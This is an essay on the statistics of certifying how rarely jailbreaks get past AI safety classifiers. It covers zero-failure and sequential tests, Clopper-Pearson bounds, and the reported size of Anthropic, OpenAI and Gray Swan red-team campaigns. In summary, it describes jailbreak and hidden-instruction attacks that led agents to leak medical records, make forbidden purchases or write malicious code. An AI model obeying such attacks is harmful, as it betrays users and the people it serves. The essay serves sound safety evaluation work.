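Many developers would expect to be in the third row. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, plans its tests for a system that fails about half as often as the requirement allows, and limits the chances of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. Such a system would fail a zero-failure test 78% of the time, because the test can't reliably distinguish a rate at the target from a rate at half the target.

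For the same reason, a clean result is weaker evidence than "95%" may suggest. A safeguard with half the target bypass rate produces a clean result 22.4% of the time, against 5% for one at the target, so a clean result shifts the odds between the two by a factor of 4.5. On Kaur's figures, with a target of one in 100, shifting those odds tenfold takes 458 clean attempts, compared with the 299 that certify the rate. A regulator who thought releasing an unsafe model was a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and began with even odds, would need a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean attempts for a target of one in 100 and 92,097 for one in 10,000, about three times the numbers in the 95% column.

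Comparing two models takes even more attempts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the bypass rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer can therefore have enough attempts to certify a rate of 1% but far too few to show that a new safeguard is better than the previous one.

### Committing to a zero-failure test

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators in which a public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate. Anyone can then calculate the required number of tests before testing starts, and the developer can't adjust the standard to suit the results. A zero-failure test fits this scheme well because the rule, 29,956 attempts with no bypass, is easy to state and check.

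A developer who agrees to a test that allows no bypasses should aim for a bypass rate far below the rate it wants to certify. For a 95% chance of certifying a rate of one in 10,000, the developer needs a safeguard with a true rate of about one in 584,000. Users may well get a much better safeguard than the certificate implies, but nobody will be able to tell from the test.

The developer also can't easily find out beforehand whether it has that much margin. Confirming a rate of one in 584,000 with its own zero-failure test would take about 1.75 million attempts, 58 times as many as the official test. It could instead rehearse with a private test the same size as the official one, but a rehearsal with no bypasses is only mildly reassuring. If every bypass rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of passing the official test after such a rehearsal would be about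 50%. Winkler and colleagues would object to that starting assumption because it treats a rate above 50% as just as likely as one below. A developer with good reason to expect a low rate could be more optimistic, but almost entirely because of that reason rather than the rehearsal.

A failed test takes fewer attempts than a passed one because the tester can stop at the first bypass, since no later attempt can change the result. In the test for one in 10,000, the tester stops after 1,000 attempts on average if the safeguard's true bypass rate is one in 1,000, and after about 9,500 if the rate is exactly at the target. Only strong safeguards need most of the 29,956 attempts, so the developers who have to run the full test are mainly those who are likely to pass.

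Retesting after a failure matters more, because it gives a safeguard more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a safeguard's bypass rate is exactly at the target, and after each failed test the developer makes a fix that doesn't lower the rate, then tests again. Each test has a 5% chance of a pass, so the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is about 40%. If the developer publishes only the last result, outsiders see an ordinary 95% certificate. One remedy is for the developer and the regulator to agree on a maximum number of tests and make each one stricter. With five tests at 99% confidence, a safeguard at the target has slightly less than a 5% chance of ever passing, but each test needs about one and a half times as many attempts.

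Each new test also needs newly drawn attempts. The easiest fix after a bypass is to block the prompt that got through. The safeguard would then pass a replay of the old attempts even if its bypass rate on all other prompts were unchanged.

A single bypass in 29,956 attempts fails the safeguard, even though the estimated rate of about one in 30,000 is a third of the permitted rate. Developers may find this hard to accept. A developer who expects such a result would do better to agree beforehand on a test that allows a few bypasses, which takes more attempts but fails fewer sound safeguards.

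## Attempts needed when some bypasses are found

A single bypass in a test can count in a safeguard's favour. A safeguard with a 1% bypass rate should let through about five of 520 attempts, so seeing only one shifts the odds toward a rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, by a factor of nearly seven under Kaur's formula. But if the two rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds toward the higher rate by a factor of 1.54.

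### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The standard way to turn a count of bypasses into an upper bound comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, which also supplied charts for planning the size of a sample. The one-sided 95% *Clopper-Pearson bound* is the largest bypass rate at which a result of k or fewer bypasses in n attempts still has at least a 5% chance. In the independent-trials model, it is the p that solves

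Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation becomes the zero-failure formula.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and finds one bypass. The sum has two terms, which simplify to

(1 − p)^99 × (1 + 99p) = 0.05.

The equation can't be solved for p algebraically, but trial and error works quickly. The left side is 8.7% at p = 4% and 3.7% at p = 5%, so the answer lies between them. It is 5.7% at p = 4.5% and 4.8% at p = 4.7%, which narrows the range further, and the answer is 4.66%. The single bypass has raised the upper bound from 2.95% to 4.66%, although the estimated rate is only 1%.

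Software gets the same answer from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Imagine that each attempt receives a random number between 0 and 1, and that it is a bypass if its number is below p. The test then has k or fewer bypasses exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p. That number follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so the bound is its 95% quantile, the value it stays below 95% of the time:

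p = B(0.95; k + 1, n − k).

For one bypass in 100 attempts, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 99) returns 0.0466, or 4.66%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) also gives a closed-form approximation that avoids Beta quantiles, but it works poorly at the low counts that matter for safeguards. In this example it gives 4.18%, about a tenth too low.

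Statisticians often call the Clopper-Pearson method "exact" because, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains, it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation. The method's *coverage*, the share of tests in which the bound is at or above the true rate, is at least 95% and usually higher.

### The Poisson shortcut

When p is small and n is large, the number of bypasses depends almost entirely on its average, m = n × p. The chance of exactly j bypasses is then close to e^(−m) × m^j / j!, the Poisson distribution. For a test that allows one bypass, the equation becomes

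e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m = 4.74. Since m = n × p, the tester needs about 4.74/p attempts. The rule of three is the same calculation with no bypasses allowed.

The multiplier depends on how many bypasses the test allows. The last three columns of the table show a safeguard's chance of passing a test of the corresponding size, depending on how its true bypass rate compares with the target.

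| Bypasses allowed | Attempts needed (95% confidence) | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate | Margin below the target needed to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 22% | 74% | 58 times |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 31% | 92% | 13 times |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 39% | 97% | 7.7 times |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 46% | 99% | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 10.51/p | 57% | 99.9% | 4.0 times |

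Allowing one bypass takes 58% more attempts than allowing none, but it is worthwhile for a developer who can run them, because the safeguard's true bypass rate then needs to be only 13 times lower than the target rate p, rather than 58 times lower. Each further bypass allowed adds fewer attempts (1.36/p for the fifth, compared with 1.75/p for the first) but also improves the odds of passing by less. A safeguard with half the target bypass rate is still hard to certify. Giving it an 80% chance of passing requires allowing 12 bypasses, which takes about 194,000 attempts for a target of one in 10,000.

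The next table gives the smallest number of attempts that certifies each target at 95% confidence, from the binomial formula.

| Target bypass rate | One bypass allowed | Two bypasses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 474,385 | 629,578 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,743,863 | 6,295,792 |

With unrounded multipliers, the Poisson shortcut overshoots every entry by just two attempts.

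The same distribution also gives lower bounds on the bypass rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) lists 95% lower bounds of 0.051/n after one bypass in n attempts, 0.355/n after two and 0.818/n after three. Three bypasses in 10,000 attempts therefore support a critic's claim that the rate is at least 0.8 in 10,000 and a developer's claim that it is at most 7.75 in 10,000.

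### Other bounds

The normal approximation fails completely when a test finds no bypasses, and it is also unreliable when a test finds only a few. Brown and colleagues calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, its usual two-sided 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 attempts but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The percentage drops because, when the tester finds exactly one bypass, the interval ends just above 0.5% with 591 attempts and just below it with 592.

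Several better methods give tighter upper bounds than Clopper-Pearson. *Wilson's* method keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when no bypasses are found. The *mid-P* method counts only half the probability of the observed result. Two Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution for the bypass rate, either a uniform prior or the *Jeffreys* prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

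The table compares the methods' one-sided 95% bounds when the tester finds no bypasses. The last column gives the chance that a safeguard with a true bypass rate of one in 10,000 passes after the number of attempts shown. This chance cannot exceed 5% for a method with a genuine 95% guarantee.

| Method | Bound after n attempts | Attempts to certify 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a safeguard at that rate passes |
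|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.00/n | 29,956 | 5.0% |
| Uniform prior | 3.00/(n + 1) | 29,955 | just over 5.0% |
| Wilson | 2.71/n | 27,053 | 6.7% |
| Mid-P | 2.30/n | 23,025 | 10.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.92/n | about 19,200 | 14.7% |

A developer could cut the test by more than a third by switching from Clopper-Pearson to the Jeffreys prior, without learning anything more about the safeguard. The mid-P bound labeled 95% is the ordinary 90% bound. Only Clopper-Pearson guarantees its stated confidence. The uniform prior comes very close in a large test, because its bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound with one extra attempt that finds no bypass. After 20 attempts, though, its chance of error is 5.8% rather than 5%.

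*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* notes that the Clopper-Pearson upper limit matches the Bayesian upper limit under an "improper" prior, one whose total weight is infinite. This prior is pessimistic because it puts unlimited weight on bypass rates close to 100%.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for small samples and call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on its coverage guarantee. Their advice concerns two-sided intervals, and they warn that one-sided intervals behave differently because the binomial distribution is skewed. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also says that skewness makes good one-sided intervals harder to construct. Thulin left the one-sided Wilson bound out of his comparison because it performs very poorly.

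Even the two-sided Jeffreys interval is unreliable for rates near zero. Its upper limit equals the Clopper-Pearson limit for half a bypass fewer than observed, so a test with no bypasses gets the limit for minus half a bypass. Brown and colleagues found that this made coverage drop sharply for rates near zero, and they proposed using the Clopper-Pearson limit for tests with no bypasses, which raises the upper limit after 30 attempts from 8.0% to 11.6%. They also argued that the Jeffreys interval closely approximates mid-P, but Thulin found an algebraic error in the argument, and with no bypasses the one-sided mid-P bound is 20% higher than the Jeffreys bound.

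Defenders of the shorter bounds argue that a 95% method should be right 95% of the time on average across possible rates, not in the worst case. Thulin notes that approximate methods usually fall short near 0% and 100%, which may not matter to someone interested in the middle of the range. Safeguard testing takes place almost entirely near 0%, so an average over all rates mostly covers rates at which nobody would try to certify a safeguard.

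As the true rate rises, coverage climbs until the rate passes one of the method's possible bounds, then drops abruptly because the result that gives that bound now counts as an error. In *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) propose a compromise that requires coverage to average at least the stated level between each drop and the next. Mid-P meets this condition at the usual confidence levels, and so does their new method, which gives shorter intervals. This standard makes sense for a scientist who estimates many different proportions, but a regulator faces one safeguard with one unknown rate. If that rate lies just above the certified value, good average coverage over nearby rates does not protect the regulator.

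Clopper-Pearson bounds are often more cautious than their stated confidence requires. In a case Garthwaite and colleagues plot, with 20 attempts and a stated confidence of 97.5%, coverage is commonly above 98.5%. They add that the excess becomes negligible as samples grow. However, it persists if the expected number of bypasses stays small. When the true rate is below about 3/n, the 95% upper bound is never too low, however large n is, because even zero bypasses in n attempts gives a bound of about 3/n.

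### Why no guaranteed bound is lower

Despite this caution, no other method with the same guarantee can give a smaller one-sided bound under two mild conditions: the bound must never decrease when more bypasses are found, and it must depend only on the result.

Clopper-Pearson gives an upper bound of 4.66% for one bypass in 100 attempts. Suppose another method gives 4%. If a safeguard's true bypass rate is 4.5%, then 5.7% of 100-attempt tests will produce one bypass or none, and in all of those the other method's bound will be 4% or less. Its bound will therefore be below the true rate more than 5% of the time. The same argument rules out any bound below Clopper-Pearson's, for any number of bypasses.

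*On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (Wang, 2010) calls an interval "smallest" if it lies inside every other interval in its class for every possible result. It credits Bol'shev (1965) and Wang (2006) with independently finding the smallest one-sided interval for a single proportion. Being smallest is a stronger property than being shortest on average, which Garthwaite and colleagues cite. The property does not extend to two-sided intervals, where other guaranteed methods can be shorter. Thulin warns that those methods have awkward properties. One method can produce a 90% interval that isn't contained in its 95% interval.

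A method could avoid the second condition by adding a random number to the result, and its coverage could then be exactly 95% at every bypass rate. But two testers with identical results would publish different bounds, and a developer could redraw the random number until it got a bound it liked.

Clopper-Pearson also requires every attempt to be scored as either a bypass or not. Some graders give partial credit, such as half a point for an answer that provides some harmful help. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) describes an interval for such scores that keeps the guarantee at every sample size and reduces to Clopper-Pearson when every score is 0 or 1.

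### Changing the plan during the test

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes that the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. The tester can then compute the bound for however many bypasses occur. For a given target bypass rate, the number of attempts also determines how many bypasses the test allows. The guarantee fails if the tester decides how many attempts to make based on the number of bypasses found.

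Suppose a developer wants to certify a bypass rate of one in 10,000 and plans 29,956 attempts with no bypass. It finds one, so it continues to 47,437 attempts, the number required when one bypass is allowed. If it finds a second, it continues to 62,956. As with retesting after a failure, each extension is another chance to pass by luck. A safeguard exactly at the target rate passes by the second stage 7.6% of the time and by the third 9.4%. If the developer is willing to extend the test until it has found six bypasses, the chance is 12.8%. With unlimited attempts, the safeguard is certain to pass eventually, because the count of bypasses will at some point fall far enough below its average.

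The same result can therefore support different bounds under different plans. If a tester plans 30,000 attempts and finds one bypass, on the last attempt, the bound is one in 6,324. If the tester instead plans to stop at the first bypass, and it comes on attempt 30,000, the bound is one in 10,014, because a safeguard with that bypass rate would go that long without a bypass only 5% of the time. Each bound is valid for its own plan, but a tester who chooses between the plans after seeing the result can't claim 95% confidence in the better one.

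Choosing the formula after seeing the result can break the guarantee in the same way. From 2004 to 2007, the online calculator at StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* treated some observed results as special cases. The change was withdrawn because coverage fell below 95% for some true rates, and the page now advises users to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval beforehand. A developer who normally reports two-sided intervals should not switch to a one-sided bound because a test found no bypasses.

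Patching the safeguard after a bypass changes the system under test, so earlier attempts no longer count toward the new system's bound.

### Sequential tests

Some methods let a tester check the results after every attempt and stop at any time. The oldest is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The tester chooses two bypass rates, one unacceptable and one comfortably good. After each attempt, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under the good rate by their probability under the bad rate. Kaur calculates the same kind of likelihood ratio for a completed test.

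Suppose the unacceptable bypass rate is one in 10,000 and the good rate is one in 100,000. The likelihood ratio of the good rate to the unacceptable rate starts at 1. A blocked attempt is slightly more likely under the good rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009. A bypass is a tenth as likely under the good rate, so it divides the ratio by ten. The safeguard passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 1/20.

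With no bypasses, the ratio reaches 20 after 33,285 attempts. One bypass raises the number to 58,868, and two raise it to 84,452. These totals are 11%, 24% and 34% more than a fixed-size test needs, but the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand how many bypasses to allow.

The protection against error comes from the ratio behaving like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is one in 10,000, each bypass cuts the ratio to a tenth and each blocked attempt raises it slightly, so that the expected ratio after the next attempt always equals the current one. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. In the same way, an unacceptable safeguard has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, however often the tester looks. If the true rate is higher than one in 10,000, the expected ratio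 falls with each attempt and the chance is lower still.

At a true bypass rate of one in 100,000, this test takes about 42,000 attempts on average, and the safeguard passes about 98% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-failure test. A safeguard with a true rate of one in 20,000 passes only about 37% of the time. A developer who expects a rate that close to the limit should choose a good rate nearer the unacceptable one, which lengthens the test.

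*Anytime-valid bounds* extend the idea from a pass or fail decision to a number that the tester can publish at any point. The tester runs a separate ratio for every candidate bypass rate, comparing each with a rate ten times lower, and rules out any candidate whose ratio ever reaches 20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out. After n attempts with k bypasses, the resulting upper bound is approximately

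(3.00 + 2.30k) / (0.9n).

The upper bound on the bypass rate after n attempts is 3.33/n with no bypasses, 5.89/n with one and 8.45/n with two, which is consistent with the worked case. With three bypasses in 100,000 attempts, the tester could claim a rate of at most one in 9,100 and keep testing. A tester who had committed in advance to 100,000 attempts could claim at most one in 12,900 from the same result.

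When bypasses are common, this bound stops improving at about 2.6 times the true rate, so a safeguard at half the target rate will usually not get a certificate however long the test runs. Comparing each candidate rate with a weighted average of many rates, instead of one rate ten times lower, lets the bound approach the true rate, but makes it looser when bypasses are rare. If the average gives equal weight to all rates from 0 to 100%, the bound after 29,956 attempts with no bypasses is 13.3/n, more than four times the fixed-size bound. Giving low rates more weight tightens the bound in this case, but the tester has to choose the weights before seeing any results.

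## The reported size of red-team campaigns

Certifying a bypass rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million attempts without a successful bypass. In 2025 a public competition drew about 1.8 million attempts, but participants spread them over 22 models and more than 60,000 succeeded. Other campaigns took thousands of hours, but their organisers published no count of attempts. The campaigns also differ in who attacked, what an attack had to achieve to count as a success, and which queries the organisers counted.

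### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic first tested its Constitutional Classifiers with outsiders through a bug bounty programme on HackerOne. It invited 405 people from 800 applications, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

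Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of the 405 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. To estimate how long these people worked, the researchers divided the usage logs into equal periods and counted those in which each participant sent anything. They calibrated the estimate with a survey that paid participants $50 per response to report their own hours. The total was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant, though the researchers warn that self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high. Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of the interval.

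No report met the standard for payment, which was to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Since a real attacker could combine several jailbreaks, the researchers also pooled each participant's reports. The best participant got only six questions answered in detail similar to the unguarded model's. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail, and only four answered the hardest, so the same attackers could have done much better or worse with different questions.

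One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in the test system, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report because the classifier had worked, so "no universal jailbreak" applies to the classifiers and not to the whole system that participants attacked.

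For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. This made their task easier, since a real attacker gets no such feedback. But participants had less reason to persist once an answer reached half the unguarded model's detail, because improving it further earned them nothing. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for Anthropic to release.

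Anthropic paid $95,000, of which almost $3,000 went to survey responses. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work. The researchers' account gives hours, reports and dollars but not the total number of queries. By definition, each of the 183 active participants made at least 15 queries, so the total was at least 2,745 and must have been many times higher.

### Ten thousand synthetic prompts

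Anthropic's automated test used 10,000 prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers created the prompts by combining published jailbreaking methods, methods from their own red teaming and automatic rewriting of text. They tested a later, more practical version of the classifiers, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's post gives bypass rates of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them, or about 8,600 and 440 bypasses.

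The grading rule was looser than in the bounty, where an answer needed half of an unguarded model's score. Here an answer counted if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two distinct harmful ones, and if a separate check did not class it as a refusal. Some of the 440 bypasses would therefore have earned nothing in the bounty. The researchers also looked for anything resembling a universal jailbreak, but no single transformation of the prompts got all ten questions answered.

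Two details make the 4.4% less certain than a sample of 10,000 suggests. Sharma and colleagues' paper describes the 86% and the figure below 5% as results on "held-out" attempts, built with methods excluded from the classifiers' training data, and gives the size of the held-out set as 5,681. If the 4.4% came from that set, there were about 250 bypasses. The statistical uncertainty hardly changes, but a certificate should state its number of attempts clearly. The researchers also set the classifiers' thresholds to block as much of their jailbreak dataset as possible, within limits on refusals of harmless requests. If they tuned on the same prompts that they later scored, the measured rate makes the classifiers look better than they are.

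### The public demo of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers switched on. The demo had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal operation it would expect to patch weaknesses as they appeared.

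Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which needed parts of the answer supplied in the prompt for the last question and substantial changes for some other questions. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000, including $25,000 it had not promised beforehand.

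Anthropic's post reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort, or roughly 11 hours and 885 interactions per person. The post's chart also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out everyone who tried but never got past it.

The post does not give the number of harmful answers that participants obtained, but a minimum follows from the levels they passed. All 339 passed the first level, four passed seven more, and two others stopped after the seventh level, which means they passed six more. The total is at least

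339 + 4 × 7 + 2 × 6 = 379 answers

that the grader considered harmful. The real total also includes everyone who stopped between the second and sixth levels, and any repeated successes. So a system that resisted a universal jailbreak for five days had probably given out harmful answers by the hundred.

Anthropic later wrote that one universal jailbreak was found in "a bug bounty program" for its first-generation classifiers. That description fits the demo. The two-month bounty on HackerOne found no universal jailbreak, and it tested a different system from the demo.

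### Four campaigns in *Constitutional Classifiers++*

Cunningham and colleagues describe four more bounty campaigns, each against a different version of the classifiers. Red-teamers queried the guarded model through an API, looking for one strategy that worked on eight CBRN questions. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. As in the first bounty, an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. A strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets six of the eight answers, so the counts include strategies that fall one or two answers short of universal.

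The oldest design used separate classifiers for the user's text and the model's answer, and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. Four of the 13 got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work by the red-teamers' own estimate. Anthropic then guarded Claude Opus 4 with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One was universal and took 100 hours to find.

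The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic built a two-stage version in which a lighter classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Red-teamers tested this system, again guarding Claude Opus 4, and found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, after 33 hours on average. The final system, meant for production, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses signals from inside the model for its first stage. Red-teamers made about 198,000 queries against it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one vulnerability, after 30 hours, which did not yield answers to all eight questions.

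The paper uses different standards for the two systems to judge how close these attacks came to being universal. No attack on the production system answered all eight questions with half the unguarded model's detail. No attack on the two-stage system answered all eight at a level "similar to" an unguarded model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve. The paper doesn't report whether any of the five attacks on the two-stage system met the lower standard. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system.

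#### Which queries counted

Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them, to leave out people who were using the programme's access for other purposes. The filter applies to whole users, so someone who sent 1,000 queries and had 60 refused contributes all 1,000 to the total, including any harmless questions sent to see how the model behaves. The filter could in principle also exclude an attacker whose queries almost never set off the classifiers, whom a tester would most want to count. Most successful attackers probably fail often enough to be included.

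Many of the counted queries may have had no chance of success. In the first bounty, only about 16% could get a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. At that rate, about 32,000 of the production campaign's 198,000 queries would have had a chance. The paper doesn't give this share for these four campaigns.

It does measure how often individual prompts succeed, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red teaming. The best of the simple classifiers that read the model's internal signals let through about 1.4% of these when used alone. The researchers kept only exchanges from people whose attempts had never served as training data, which makes the test fairer than one on familiar attacks. But the attacks were still replayed, so the attackers could not adapt to the new classifier.

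#### Comparing the four systems

Anthropic ranks the systems by discovery rate because each received a different number of queries. The rate fell from 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the oldest design to 0.0088 for the next two and 0.0051 for the production system. But the production system's figure comes from a single discovery. If vulnerabilities occurred randomly at the two-stage system's rate, the production system's 198,000 queries would produce at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence that the production system is harder to break than the two-stage one.

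The protocol also changed between the second and third campaigns. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid a bonus for each answer at least three quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's, and paid less than before for attacks that worked on only some of the questions. Red-teamers no longer spent API credits on their queries. The sample questions should raise the discovery rate by helping attackers. Free queries could lower it, because people may send more of them per idea.

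Discovery times have a similar problem. The paper reports that the production system had the highest minimum time to a vulnerability, at 30 hours. That system had only one discovery, so its minimum is also its average, which is below the two-stage system's average of 33 hours. The fastest of five discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

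Both bounty hunters and outside organizations tested these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI for red teaming various versions of the system. In its 2025 post, Anthropic thanks UK AISI and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, for testing other prototypes. Neither acknowledgement includes the number of attempts, so the published counts leave out much of the expert testing of these classifiers.

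### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run its bounties in private. Its first biology bounty, in July 2025, covered ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got it to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT‑5, with testing to begin on 16 September. OpenAI invited vetted red-teamers and accepted applications from others, who had to include a 150-word plan.

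To win OpenAI's larger prize, a single prompt had to work on all ten questions, each in a fresh conversation, "without prompting moderation". A strategy that needed rewording for each question could win only the smaller prize. Anthropic's high-risk category is much broader, since six answers out of eight are enough. Even if OpenAI announced that nobody had won, the safeguard could still have let through many individual harmful answers.

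OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shortened the list to five questions. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop program for coding agents, and offered a top reward of $25,000. Applications opened on 23 April, and testing was to end on 27 July. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme that began with GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI may have raised the reward because the old one had attracted too few successful attacks, or simply to attract more skilled people.

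None of these announcements gives the number of participants, attempts or hours, or the result of an earlier round. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but they don't apply to the number of queries or the number of people who sent them.

### Red teaming of GPT-6 Astra

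According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release in September, the company checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, ran a new wave of attacks with its latest automated red-teamers, and continued its internal and external red teaming. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The post does not say how many requests were in the set, how many attempts the red-teamers made, or how long they worked.

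The 91.5% and the 98.2% that Astra scored on jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm aren't directly comparable, because the two sets cover different domains. OpenAI also assembled both sets to be difficult, so neither score is the share of real attacks that Astra stops. Retesting old jailbreaks also does little to certify a rate, because OpenAI had already fixed the weaknesses that those prompts exploited.

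OpenAI's system card for Astra describes its safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report. The full report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which advises its leadership on releases, and contains details that OpenAI considers useful to attackers. What OpenAI publishes about a campaign may therefore omit information that its decision-makers saw.

### Gray Swan's public competitions

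By far the largest count comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 participants took part and shared a prize pool of $171,800. An attempt succeeded if it made the agent break its rules, such as by leaking another patient's medical records, making a forbidden purchase or writing malicious code. An automated judge scored submissions, and human experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart handled appeals.

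Participants caused more than 62,000 violations, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour. Gray Swan and UK AISI later made a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. A developer could not use results like these to certify a low bypass rate for any of the models, however many attempts were made.

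Even if none of the 1.8 million attempts had succeeded, they would be weaker evidence than the total suggests, because they were spread across many models and scenarios. Divided evenly, they come to about 82,000 per model, less than half of the 198,000 queries in Anthropic's production campaign, and about 1,860 per combination of model and scenario. The prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, among other things, so participants probably focused on the easier combinations and made fewer attempts on the hard ones.

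The success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per user session. Dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The paper divides violations by sessions, which can contain several attempts, and its overall average is 12.7%. Applying that percentage to all 1.8 million attempts would give almost four times the actual number of violations. The session rate was 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when the attacker hid instructions in material that the agent read.

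In the later competition on hidden instructions, Dziemian and colleagues counted both chats and submissions. A *chat* is one interaction in which a participant tries an attack and sees the agent's response. A *submission* is a chat that the participant chose to send for judging. Participants made 271,588 chats and sent 67,634 of them for judging. 8,648 submissions succeeded, which is 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions.

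Counting by chat assumes that the three quarters of chats nobody submitted were all failures. This is mostly plausible because participants wanted prizes and could see what the agent had done. But some may have overlooked a success or not bothered to submit a second one, and each such case makes the rate per chat too low. Before counting, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario so that participants could not inflate the totals by resending a prompt, but a copy with one word changed still counts as a new attempt.

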